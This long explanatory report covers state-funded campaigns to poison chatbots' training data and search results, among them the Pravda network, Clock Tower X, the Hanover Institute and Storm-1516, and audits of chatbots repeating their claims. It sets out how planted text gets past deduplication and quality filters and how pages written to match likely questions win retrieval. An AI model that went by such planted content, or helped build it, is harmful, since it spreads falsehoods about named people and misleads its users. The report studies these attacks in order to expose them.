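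Deduplication removes nearly all of the government's advantage when the copies are exact, but a program that compares whole pages may miss a ministry's paragraph inside otherwise different articles. Datasets like FineWeb are deduplicated one crawl at a time, so a copy of the accusation can enter again with every crawl. The journalist's own articles can too, if they are still online.

Rewording text used to be expensive, so coordinated campaigns often posted identical messages, which exposed them. Kunst and colleagues describe commercial tools that turn one instruction into thousands of differently worded messages. They also cite leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm whose "Smart Propaganda System" profiles political targets and generates content at scale. These tools mostly produce social media posts, but the same method would get past a deduplication program that looks for matching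 text.

Quality filters are less likely to help. Zhang and colleagues expected their false comparisons to pass most filters, because the text was in normal English and lacked the leftover web code that filters look for, but they did not test this. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides some evidence that planted text can pass, since propaganda in the comments on web pages did not seem to lower the pages' quality ratings. The paper estimates that an attempt has only a 0.13% chance of reaching a training corpus, but a government with its own news sites doesn't have to rely on comment sections, so its pages should have a much better chance. Official news is also usually fluent and correctly spelled, which should help it pass quality filters.

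Later training on clean text weakened the language-switching trigger even without contradicting it, and an accusation that appeared only a few hundred times early in pretraining might fade too. In post-training, a developer could also teach the model to attribute accusations to their sources or to be cautious about private individuals, which would protect the journalist even if the developer had never heard of her. But the planted preferences survived ordinary post-training, so a developer can't assume it will remove a false belief that it doesn't address.

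New reporting would help only once a developer trains a model on it. Suppose a court clears the journalist and 100 independent pages report the verdict. Most would have to repeat the charge to explain the verdict, so the number of pages linking her name with foreign money would rise from 240 to as many as 340. The model would have to learn what the verdict was, not just which words tend to appear near her name.

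## Websites built for chatbots to read

Some governments pay for websites meant for AI systems to read. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, named the practice "LLM grooming" in a February 2025 report on a Russian network. Some journalists call it "LLM poisoning". A model can be trained on the pages or retrieve them when it answers a question. Influencing answers through retrieval takes much less text, because one page can shape an answer if it ranks high enough for the question.

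Marketing firms sell the same service to companies that want chatbots to recommend their products, so the technique is neither secret nor difficult. In the documented cases, though, the campaigns that attack individual politicians and dissidents by name are mostly written for people rather than chatbots.

### The Pravda network

In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed 193 websites that it called Portal Kombat. Most people now call them the Pravda network, after the Russian word for "truth", which appears in many of their addresses. VIGINUM found that the sites automatically republished material from Russian news agencies, official bodies and pro-Russian social media accounts, and had no original content. The agency traced them to TigerWeb, a web design company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

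NewsGuard later counted 150 sites, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*. About 40 targeted Ukraine, with addresses such as News-Kiev.ru and Kherson-News.ru, and about 70 targeted the rest of Europe. Together the sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or roughly 66 a day per site. Generative AI makes this kind of output even easier, and Huo reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has used it to publish more.

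Hardly anyone reads the articles. The American Sunlight Project pointed out that the sites also had clumsy machine translation, poor layouts and no search function. A publisher that wanted human readers would presumably have fixed some of this, so the group inferred that the likely audience was machines.

The inference is reasonable but unproven. A contractor paid by the article would also produce millions of pages and neglect their design. The American Sunlight Project itself considered other explanations, such as an attempt to flood the web so that people would see the same claims wherever they looked. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who has run fake news sites, told an audience there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark shows that pro-Russian propagandists had thought of influencing AI this way, but he is not known to run the Pravda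 network.

It is also unclear whether chatbots absorb the articles in training or retrieve them when answering a question. Meduza's headline refers to training data, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "retrieved data". NewsGuard's audit found chatbots repeating the network's claims, which could have come from either source. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text from training data, should limit the network's influence in training because so much of its text is copied. But it would probably miss translations, which could have more influence in languages with little other news.

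The network's claims about people depend on its sources. NewsGuard identified at least 207 false narratives that the sites spread during the first three years of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, including accusations that Volodymyr Zelenskyy misused American military aid. If a state agency attacked a Russian exile, the attack would probably appear on the network too, perhaps in several languages. NewsGuard's count does not show how often that happens.

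### "GPT framing results"

The Pravda network's purpose has to be inferred, but one contractor working for Israel stated its purpose in a contract. Clock Tower X, owned by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign until that July, registered with the US Department of Justice as a foreign agent in September 2025. American law requires this of companies that do political work for foreign governments. In its contract, the firm promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of a Washington think tank that argues for a more restrained foreign policy. Havas, a French advertising group working for the Israeli government, was the client. Eran Shayovich, chief of staff at Israel's foreign ministry, was the official in charge.

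Websites were a small part of the contract's stated output. Shaw reports in *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) that Clock Tower X also had to make 100 original videos, graphics and other items a month, plus 5,000 variants, and deliver 50 million paid views. The first contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of 2025. A December filing raised the amount to $9 million.

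Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* puts the total at $46.5 million. A contract schedule that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June accounts for $31.5 million of this, in seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October 2026. All are labelled "Digital Advertising", so the filing does not show how much was spent on text for chatbots. The firm was also sending text messages and, according to Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026), running a network of paid influencers.

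Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how the team designed the sites. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform and tested what it would pick up from the sites. It was most likely to pick up material with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, said that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but that publishers can make their information more likely to be retrieved.

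By spring 2026 there were at least 11 sites, each with its own identity. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* lists several, including Econora on trade, Justorium on law, Paxpoint on Israel's "commitment to peace" and Truth About Iran. Two of the sites are presented as fact-checkers.

### What the Israeli-funded sites say about people

One Clock Tower X article asserts that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. Another questions the accepted account of the death of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old girl whom the Israeli military killed in Gaza in 2024. Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the Drop Site investigation, adds that FactSignal, one of the supposed fact-checkers, has articles discrediting dead journalists as Hamas terrorists.

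The article's charge against "a majority" could also harm people it doesn't name. "Links" could mean fighting for Hamas or only working for a television channel that Hamas runs. If a chatbot learns the general claim and someone asks about a Gaza reporter on whom little else has been written, it may treat her as probably linked to Hamas. No one has tested whether the Clock Tower X articles have this effect.

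Israel's government makes similar accusations under its own name. JNS's *Israeli minister shares report on ‘so-called’ journalists’ terror ties* describes a website where the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs says that many of the journalists killed in Gaza were not journalists. A chatbot that retrieved the ministry's page and a Clock Tower X page might treat them as two independent sources, even though the Israeli government paid for both.

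The contractor's sites also cite each other. An article about Gaza that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in July supports its account of the territory's history with links to Allyvia and FactSignal, both part of the same network. Market Brew's tests had favoured well-sourced text, and these links look like sourcing to a reader who doesn't know who owns the sites. Schuster and colleagues found that models can favour a repeated claim over a more credible one, even when a single source repeats it, so circular citation may influence models as well as readers.

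*How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the network also targeted anti-war protesters after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, publishing articles that tied them to funding linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Justorium also targeted Wikipedia, which chatbots rely on, in a January 2026 article alleging coordinated manipulation of the site's pages about Israel and Gaza, according to Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*.

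### The contractor's defence

Parscale denies running a foreign influence campaign. He told the Washington Examiner that the newspaper had not "uncovered" anything, because his filings disclose the sites, and that he was correcting demonstrably false claims by Iran. Many of the articles condemn foreign influence on Americans. When asked whether this was ironic for a network funded by a foreign government, he said it was not ironic to point out foreign disinformation while correcting it.

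Every site has a notice at the bottom saying that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel, and the U.S. Department of Justice's register shows that the firm filed new material every few days in June and July 2026. An earlier Israeli-funded campaign was much less open. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying a firm called STOIC $2 million to influence Democratic members of Congress. Investigators had to infer from a shared internet address that related websites had the same owner (Michigan Public, 2024).

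A notice on a web page helps a chatbot's user only if the chatbot mentions it. Drop Site asked five chatbots about the latest news on Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the site's Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. Perplexity responded that it gives people citations and links so they can read the originals and reach their own conclusions.

Readers have to judge article by article whether the sites correct falsehoods. Iran spreads false stories, and a government is entitled to rebut them. But that right doesn't justify accusing most of a territory's journalists of terrorist ties without evidence about each one.

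### A think tank without authors

A second contractor's site, calling itself the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, began publishing on 6 August 2026 and had at least 100 reports little more than a week later, none with a byline. A small notice says that Piro, an American advertising firm, distributes the material for Israel's government advertising agency. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) ran 12 of the articles through GPTZero, a program that detects machine-written text, which classed 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, but another one, Pangram, also classed the main text of three articles as AI-written in tests for 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*.

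The institute defends the missing names on its website by arguing that a finding should be judged by its sources, that the subject attracts harassment, and that the notice already identifies the responsible firm. 404 Media found that the articles often did not link to their sources, which weakens the first argument.

Piro's filings describe factual material to educate the American public. Unlike Clock Tower X's contract, they never state an aim of influencing language models, as Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* notes. The evidence that the site is meant for chatbots is indirect but fairly strong. Its headlines are the kind of questions people ask chatbots, and it has an llms.txt file, which makes a website easier for language models to read. Piro also advertises a service called "AI Story Optimization", and its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, wrote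 on LinkedIn that the firm had spent months working out how chatbots compose their answers.

The filed invoices are for $900,000 and $100,000. Some reports give only the smaller sum as the campaign's budget. The larger invoice covers written content, audience research, scripts and social media distribution, so the website itself may have cost much less.

Hanover Institute's articles are more careful than Clock Tower X's. *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) begins by stating that no court has convicted anyone. It explains that the International Criminal Court's warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister required only the lowest of three standards of proof. It reports that a United Nations commission, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International have each found that Israel committed war crimes, and it labels Israel's food delivery figures as claims by a party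 to the conflict.

The article's slant comes from which facts it includes and the order in which it presents them. After answering the legal question, it turns to research on antisemitism, including a finding that 26.9% of 1,504 comments on British media pages during the fighting of May 2021 were antisemitic. It acknowledges that none of this research measures whether the accusations against Israel are accurate. A chatbot that summarised the page could still bring up antisemitism when answering a question about war crimes.

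The critics in the article are mainly organisations. It reports that NGO Monitor, a pro-Israel advocacy group, has linked 157 groups in the United States and 111 in Canada to an "anti-Israel network", and adds that NGO Monitor does not publish its criteria. The contractor attributed the claim and included the caveat, but a model could easily repeat the numbers without either.

Rosenberg told Politico that his firm was publishing accurate, sourced facts to counter misinformation about Israel. Judging by the war crimes article, that defence is stronger than Parscale's, although the site's name and design still suggest an independent institute. In September, Thakker's *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (2026) described another site that appeared to have the same purpose.

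### Did the chatbots cite the sites?

The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of Clock Tower X's Israeli-funded sites. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in April 2026, using wording taken from one of the sites, ChatGPT cited none of them. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were incorporating its information, but declined to provide data.

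Drop Site had more success in July, when it asked Perplexity whether more military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "yes", and the first source it listed was Allyvia, a Clock Tower X site devoted to that argument. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network.

The Hanover Institute produced the same disagreement within weeks. According to Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026), Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing its articles in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. When Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* tried similar questions on ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, none used Hanover as a source. (Novara credits the successful tests to Piro, but Calcalist and Politis both credit Politico.)

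These results can all be right. Chatbots depend on search systems whose results change, and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude's results can vary from one moment to the next. The testers also asked different questions. Few independent pages are likely to address the exact question of whether the United States would benefit from more military cooperation with Israel, whereas thousands could answer a question about Hamas. Drop Site also ran its tests three months after Axios did, and search engines may have ranked the sites higher by then.

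However, a citation doesn't show that the site changed the answer. Perplexity might have answered "yes" without Allyvia, based on other pages or its training. To find out, a tester would have to ask the same question many times with the network's sites available and many times with them blocked. None of the reports describes such a test.

The evidence that chatbots were trained on the sites is weaker still. Drop Site used Anthropic's Claude Fable to search Common Crawl's monthly archives for the sites, checked a sample by hand, and found that the archive had begun to collect them early in 2026. Responsible Statecraft later wrote that chatbots, Copilot and Gemini in particular, "had been successfully trained" on the sites. But their inclusion in Common Crawl shows only that the text was available, and a few hundred articles might have little effect on what a model learns about subjects as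 heavily covered as Israel and Gaza.

Ynet, summarising an investigation by *Time*, reports frustration in Jerusalem with the results of Parscale's campaign for Israel. That complaint also covers influencers and advertising, so it is weak evidence of how well the chatbot sites worked.

### Russian stories about foreign politicians

Storm-1516, the Russian operation that spread the story of Zelenskyy's superyacht, specialises in false stories about individuals. It often begins with a video in which a paid actor or an AI-generated figure poses as a witness. A website that imitates a local newspaper or television station then reports the "testimony", and sympathetic influencers share the report. VIGINUM counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. Dougan, a former sheriff's deputy from Florida who fled to Moscow, supplied many of the fake newspapers.

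In September 2024 one such site, posing as a nonexistent San Francisco television station, claimed that Kamala Harris, then vice president and a presidential candidate, had left a girl paralysed in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. Microsoft attributed the story to Storm-1516. Before the German election of February 2025, Storm-1516 accused Robert Habeck, the economy minister and the Greens' candidate for chancellor, of corruption worth €100 million involving paintings from a Berlin collection. In July 2024 a French-language site used a video and a forged invoice to claim that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had bought a €4.5 million Bugatti, which the carmaker denied.

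Such stories suit chatbots well, whether or not by design, because they contain names, dates and sums of money and appear on sites that look like independent local news outlets. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* describes a 2024 NewsGuard audit in which chatbots repeated stories from Dougan's sites, such as one about a wiretap at Donald Trump's Florida home, and often cited the sites as reliable.

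Dougan's sites were online well before he spoke in Moscow about changing AI, and a staged video shared by influencers is meant for people. The audit does not show that Storm-1516 set out to influence models, but Dougan's speech suggests that he later saw the models' use of his material as an opportunity.

Harris, Habeck and Zelenska had press offices and fact-checkers to answer the claims against them. Independent journalists investigated each story, so a chatbot that later searched for it would find the denial as well as the accusation. A story spread the same way about an exiled blogger might not be fact-checked at all.

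### Dissidents in OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI sees a different part of these campaigns, because some operators use ChatGPT to write their material. Its threat reports describe accounts it has banned for this. The evidence comes from private conversations with the chatbot, so OpenAI can observe the operators unusually closely, but outsiders cannot check most of what it reports.

The February 2025 report describes an operation, probably Chinese, that generated English comments attacking Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's elite school who now lives in the United States. The same operation wrote long Spanish articles criticizing the United States and placed them in Latin American newspapers. The comments drew little engagement. The articles were more successful, and crawlers are more likely to find them because they are on ordinary news sites, but they were not about Cai.

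In June 2025 OpenAI reported another Chinese operation, whose social media comments included attacks on Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in her province. The same report described a similar domestic campaign in the Philippines, where a marketing company generated comments supporting President Ferdinand Marcos Jr and mocking his vice president, Sara Duterte.

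The most detailed case came to light in February 2026. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Other reports the user uploaded described work against dissidents abroad. Operators had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate one dissident and circulated a false obituary and pictures of a gravestone for another, who was alive.

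OpenAI published no evidence that these operators wanted chatbots to read what they wrote. They used a chatbot as a writing tool, mostly for posts meant to sway or frighten people. Many social media platforms restrict crawlers, so much of the text may never enter a training set. But a false obituary on an open website could mislead a chatbot that searches the web, because it contains a simple factual claim that few news outlets would confirm or correct.

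### How the operations compare

The operations differ most in whom they attack and in how well anyone can show that they were writing for machines.

| Operation | Secrecy | Volume | People it attacks | Evidence that AI was the audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Investigators had to trace the operator | 3.6 million articles in 2024 | Ukraine's leaders, among many other subjects | Inferred from the sites' design and low readership |
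| Clock Tower X | Notices and public filings, on sites that look independent | Hundreds of articles on at least 11 sites | Gaza journalists and anti-war protesters | Stated in the contract |
| Hanover Institute | Notices and public filings, on a site that looks like a think tank | At least 100 articles in just over a week | Mainly critical organisations | The site's format and the contractor's advertising |
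| Storm-1516 and Dougan's sites | Fake newspapers and staged witnesses | 77 operations in about 19 months | Named politicians and their families | Dougan's later remark, but nothing for individual stories |
| Chinese operations reported by OpenAI | Fake accounts and forged documents | No reliable total | Named dissidents and a Japanese leader | None |

The number of articles a site publishes is a poor guide to the risk. The Pravda network publishes more articles in 15 minutes than the Hanover Institute did in its first week, yet Politico found chatbots citing Hanover almost immediately. Millions of copied articles might matter in training if deduplication doesn't remove them, but a small set of pages that closely match users' questions is better suited to retrieval.

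The operations that most clearly wrote for AI have mostly argued about wars, institutions and groups of people, while those that attacked individuals by name wrote for human readers. There is no technical reason an operation couldn't write for AI about a named person. An intelligence service could commission 20 neutral-sounding articles about one exile, with headlines such as "Who funds her?" and "Has she been charged with terrorism?", for far less than Piro's fee. Clock Tower X and Piro had to compete with thousands of other pages about Gaza, but articles about a little-known exile might have almost no competition.

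## When the chatbot searches the web

A page written for chatbots affects their answers fastest through web search, because a chatbot can find the page and use it within hours. Developers added search so that chatbots could answer questions about recent events, but it also exposed them to whatever ranks highly, including text from governments and their contractors. Since 2025, several organisations have tested how often chatbots repeat stories that states spread. Their results range from 5% to about 70% of answers, mostly because they chose different questions and counted the answers differently.

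### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether an exiled journalist takes money from a foreign government. The chatbot first decides whether to search or to answer from what it learned in training. It is more likely to search if the question concerns a recent event or an unfamiliar name.

The chatbot then turns the question into search queries, often several. Huo reports that Google told NPR its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can run multiple related searches and combine what they find. The user's wording affects the queries. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) warns that a false assumption in a question can steer a model toward unreliable answers. The question "Why did she take foreign money?" contains such an assumption, and a search for those words will favour pages that accuse her of it.

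Next, a search engine ranks the matching pages, partly by the links that point to them. PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, gives a page p the score

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q),

where the sum covers every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the total number of pages, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The formula treats a link in an article that exposes a propaganda site exactly like a link that recommends the site. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), an audit for NewsGuard, Marc Faddoul of the Paris non-profit AI Forensics suggests that news coverage of the Pravda network could have pushed its sites up the results in this way. That is possible but uncertain, because search engines now use many other signals and publishers can mark a link so that it carries little or no weight.

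The system then opens some of the pages and picks out the passages that best match the question. It may choose a planted page over a much better one. A planted article headlined "Who funds her?" answers the question in its first line, while a long newspaper profile of the journalist may never mention foreign money, because nobody had accused her of taking any when it was published.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the passages. It may drop the words that attribute an accusation to a ministry, and models tend to favour government sources and repeated text. The links beside the answer do not always show where a claim came from. Huo cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

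A planted claim has to get through every step, so its chance of reaching the answer this way is a product:

P(claim repeated) = P(search) × P(page retrieved | search) × P(claim repeated | page retrieved).

The second factor depends mostly on the search engine and what else is online about the journalist, while the third depends mostly on the model. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* similarly divides the problem into how the system words its queries, which sources it puts first and how it uses what it finds.

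### One invented page

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how little text it takes to change chatbots' answers. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that doesn't exist, and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account. In less than 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking when asked about the topic. Claude did not treat the ranking as genuine. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

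The page reached the chatbots through search, although Schneier's title mentions training data. Futurism explains that the chatbots' training data had nothing on the subject, so they looked it up. Nobody else had written about it. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for the topic show a flat line.

A search for a provincial reporter's name and the word "bribe" may return almost as few results. A security service that published one page accusing the reporter would then have a good chance of supplying the chatbot's only source. But the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot would repeat the accusation. Germain's claim was harmless and about himself, and developers may train their models to be more careful with allegations of crime. The question also led straight to his page. Someone who asked only who Thomas Germain was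 would presumably have got an answer about his work for the BBC. By analogy, a planted accusation is most dangerous when the user has already heard a rumour and asks about it.

Germain's head start was hard to overcome. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a page about a later contest that she had supposedly won, but the chatbot she was trying to influence kept naming Germain. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that other pages had probably helped him, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was false.

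But debunking also changed at least one answer. When a reader of Schneier's blog asked Grok the same question on the day of the post, Grok called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion and explained that his article was deliberately fake. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that an article denying an accusation can spread it or correct it, depending on how well the model interprets the article.

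### Testing chatbots on state-backed stories

Hardly anyone but Germain had written about his subject, but audits of state propaganda mostly use stories about wars and governments, for which more reliable sources usually exist. The best-known audit is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. It asked about each story neutrally, then with a leading question that assumed the story was true, and then as a propagandist who wanted help spreading it. One question was why Volodymyr Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. The app had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the ban as fact.

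The chatbots repeated the false stories in 151 of the 450 answers (34%). Only 56 answers linked to a false Pravda article, and some of those debunked the story, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers contained no such link. Some of these came from the two chatbots that never cite sources. But the Pravda network copies its stories from Russian state media and other outlets, so a chatbot could also have found them elsewhere. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites and were repeating Russian falsehoods from other Russian propaganda sites instead.

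Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far fewer false answers. On one day in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that major media had widely debunked, and five matched very specific Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

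Only 21 answers supported a false claim, and 34 (8.2%) linked to a Pravda site. Just four used such a link to support a false claim, which is 11.8% of the answers that linked to the network and about 1% of all answers. Of the other 30 answers that linked to it, a third presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

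Two later tests focused on sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. It recorded whether each answer cited a Russian state outlet or a site with documented links to the Russian state, not whether the answer was false. Such citations were fairly common, but only two links led to the Pravda network. When asked to list Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited the same RT article in Italian, Spanish and German, using a copy reposted on an Azerbaijani website.

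Demos, a British think tank, tested how five AI models responded to claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, which the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the study, Mistral's model confirmed the foundation's false claim that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. Of the 3,000 answers from the five models, 52% refuted the foundation's claims, but 31% used them without mentioning their source.

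In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories from China, Iran and Russia, asking each chatbot a neutral and a leading question about every story. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The summaries on search pages did worse overall than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

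The highest figures come from the Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because mainstream media had barely covered them.

| Audit | Systems | Answers | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 450 | Repeated a false story, even with a caution | 34% |
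| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 | 300 | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| InternetUA on Demos, July 2026 | 5 | 3,000 | Supported or amplified the foundation's claims | About 17% |
| Huo, July 2026 | 6 | 180 | Debunked a false story | About 75% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | 128 each | Repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites | 70% and 71% |

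### Why the figures differ

The figures in the table do not show a trend, or that chatbots are wrong about Russia 70% of the time. GDI looked for subjects with little reliable coverage, so its figure applies only to such subjects. Most of the other audits used stories that the testers already knew were false, and ordinary users may seldom ask about them. ISD asked about broad topics such as peace talks and refugees, but measured only which sources the chatbots cited. Google told NPR that the questions in its test were "rare" and did not represent normal use.

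The wording of the questions matters too. In the ISD test, the chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. An audit's overall figure is a weighted average,

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of questions of type i and rᵢ is the rate for that type. Maristany de las Casas used the three types equally, which gives (11 + 18 + 24)/3 ≈ 18%. With only neutral questions, he would have reported 11% for the same chatbots. A third of NewsGuard's questions in March 2025 came from its imaginary propagandist, whereas NPR's test had no such questions. A user who asks neutrally about a critic may therefore get a better answer than NewsGuard's average suggests, and a user who repeats a rumour may get a worse one.

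Testers also disagree about what counts as a failure. Meta's chatbot told NPR that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a fake video. The chatbot said it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph and again at the end. NewsGuard's March 2025 rules counted a false claim as misinformation even if the chatbot added a caution. NPR put partly accurate answers in a separate "muddled" category and did not count them as debunked. But when it compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only answers that didn't challenge the story at all as failures.

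Web search and changes in the products explain part of the rest. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard's general audits, which cover many kinds of false news stories, found false claims in 18% of answers in 2024 and 35% a year later. In 2024 most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics. By 2025 they were answering all of NewsGuard's prompts, often from the web, so questions they once declined could now get right or wrong answers. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of a little over 28% for January 2026.

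Results for a single chatbot are less stable. Claude did better than its rivals in earlier audits, but in April 2026 Marchl and colleagues found that it repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of answers to typical users' questions. That was three answers out of 20, so if the questions were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

The evidence on the effect of language is mixed. In the ISD test, the rate of Russian citations varied little between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, all of which have plenty of independent news. Sadeghi cites tests by *The Times* and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in smaller languages such as Gaelic and Finnish. Li and colleagues found that retrieval from state media aimed at foreign audiences widened the differences between a model's answers in different languages.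 What a chatbot says about an exile could therefore depend on the language of the question.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results. It sells ratings of news sites, and four days after publishing its March 2025 audit, it launched a service to protect AI models from foreign influence operations. NewsGuard (2025) promoted the service by citing reports of infected models. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions. These concerns don't show that the audit is wrong, and the later test with NPR, which used NewsGuard's fact-checks, was fairly favourable to the chatbots.

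### False stories about officials

Some of the tests involved named people, mostly politicians. One story, a fake report in the style of the Romanian news channel Digi24, used AI-generated audio of Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, to claim that he had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Euronews (2025) reports that six chatbots, including Copilot, repeated the claim as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, Copilot had stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025 but then used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, as sources.

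Fake videos from March 2026 showed the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Fact-checkers debunked the videos and, months later, asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally known artists had criticised him (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*). The answer was yes in 11 of 24 cases. In Russian, Claude gave the singer Serj Tankian as its main example, but the fact-checkers could find no such criticism by him.

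Tankian was not among the musicians the fact-checkers identified in the fake videos, so the model may have guessed instead of repeating planted text. The question was also broad enough that a true example might exist. The test is therefore weak evidence that the fake videos influenced the chatbots. But it shows that an answer about one person can misrepresent another, since Claude attributed political views to Tankian that he may never have expressed.

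Grosu and Pashinyan could at least rely on journalists to notice a lie about them. None of the audits cited here was designed to test accusations against dissidents or local reporters, so none measures how often chatbots repeat them.

### How much a fact-check helps

Huo cites a working paper in which Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The NPR test produced a similar pattern for one chatbot, Claude, which cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have caused the errors, or the stories Claude got wrong may have had little other coverage.

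Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports the same effect in a test of four models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, but only 76% of the others. Of all the answers, 16% would have left a reader unsure whether the story was true.

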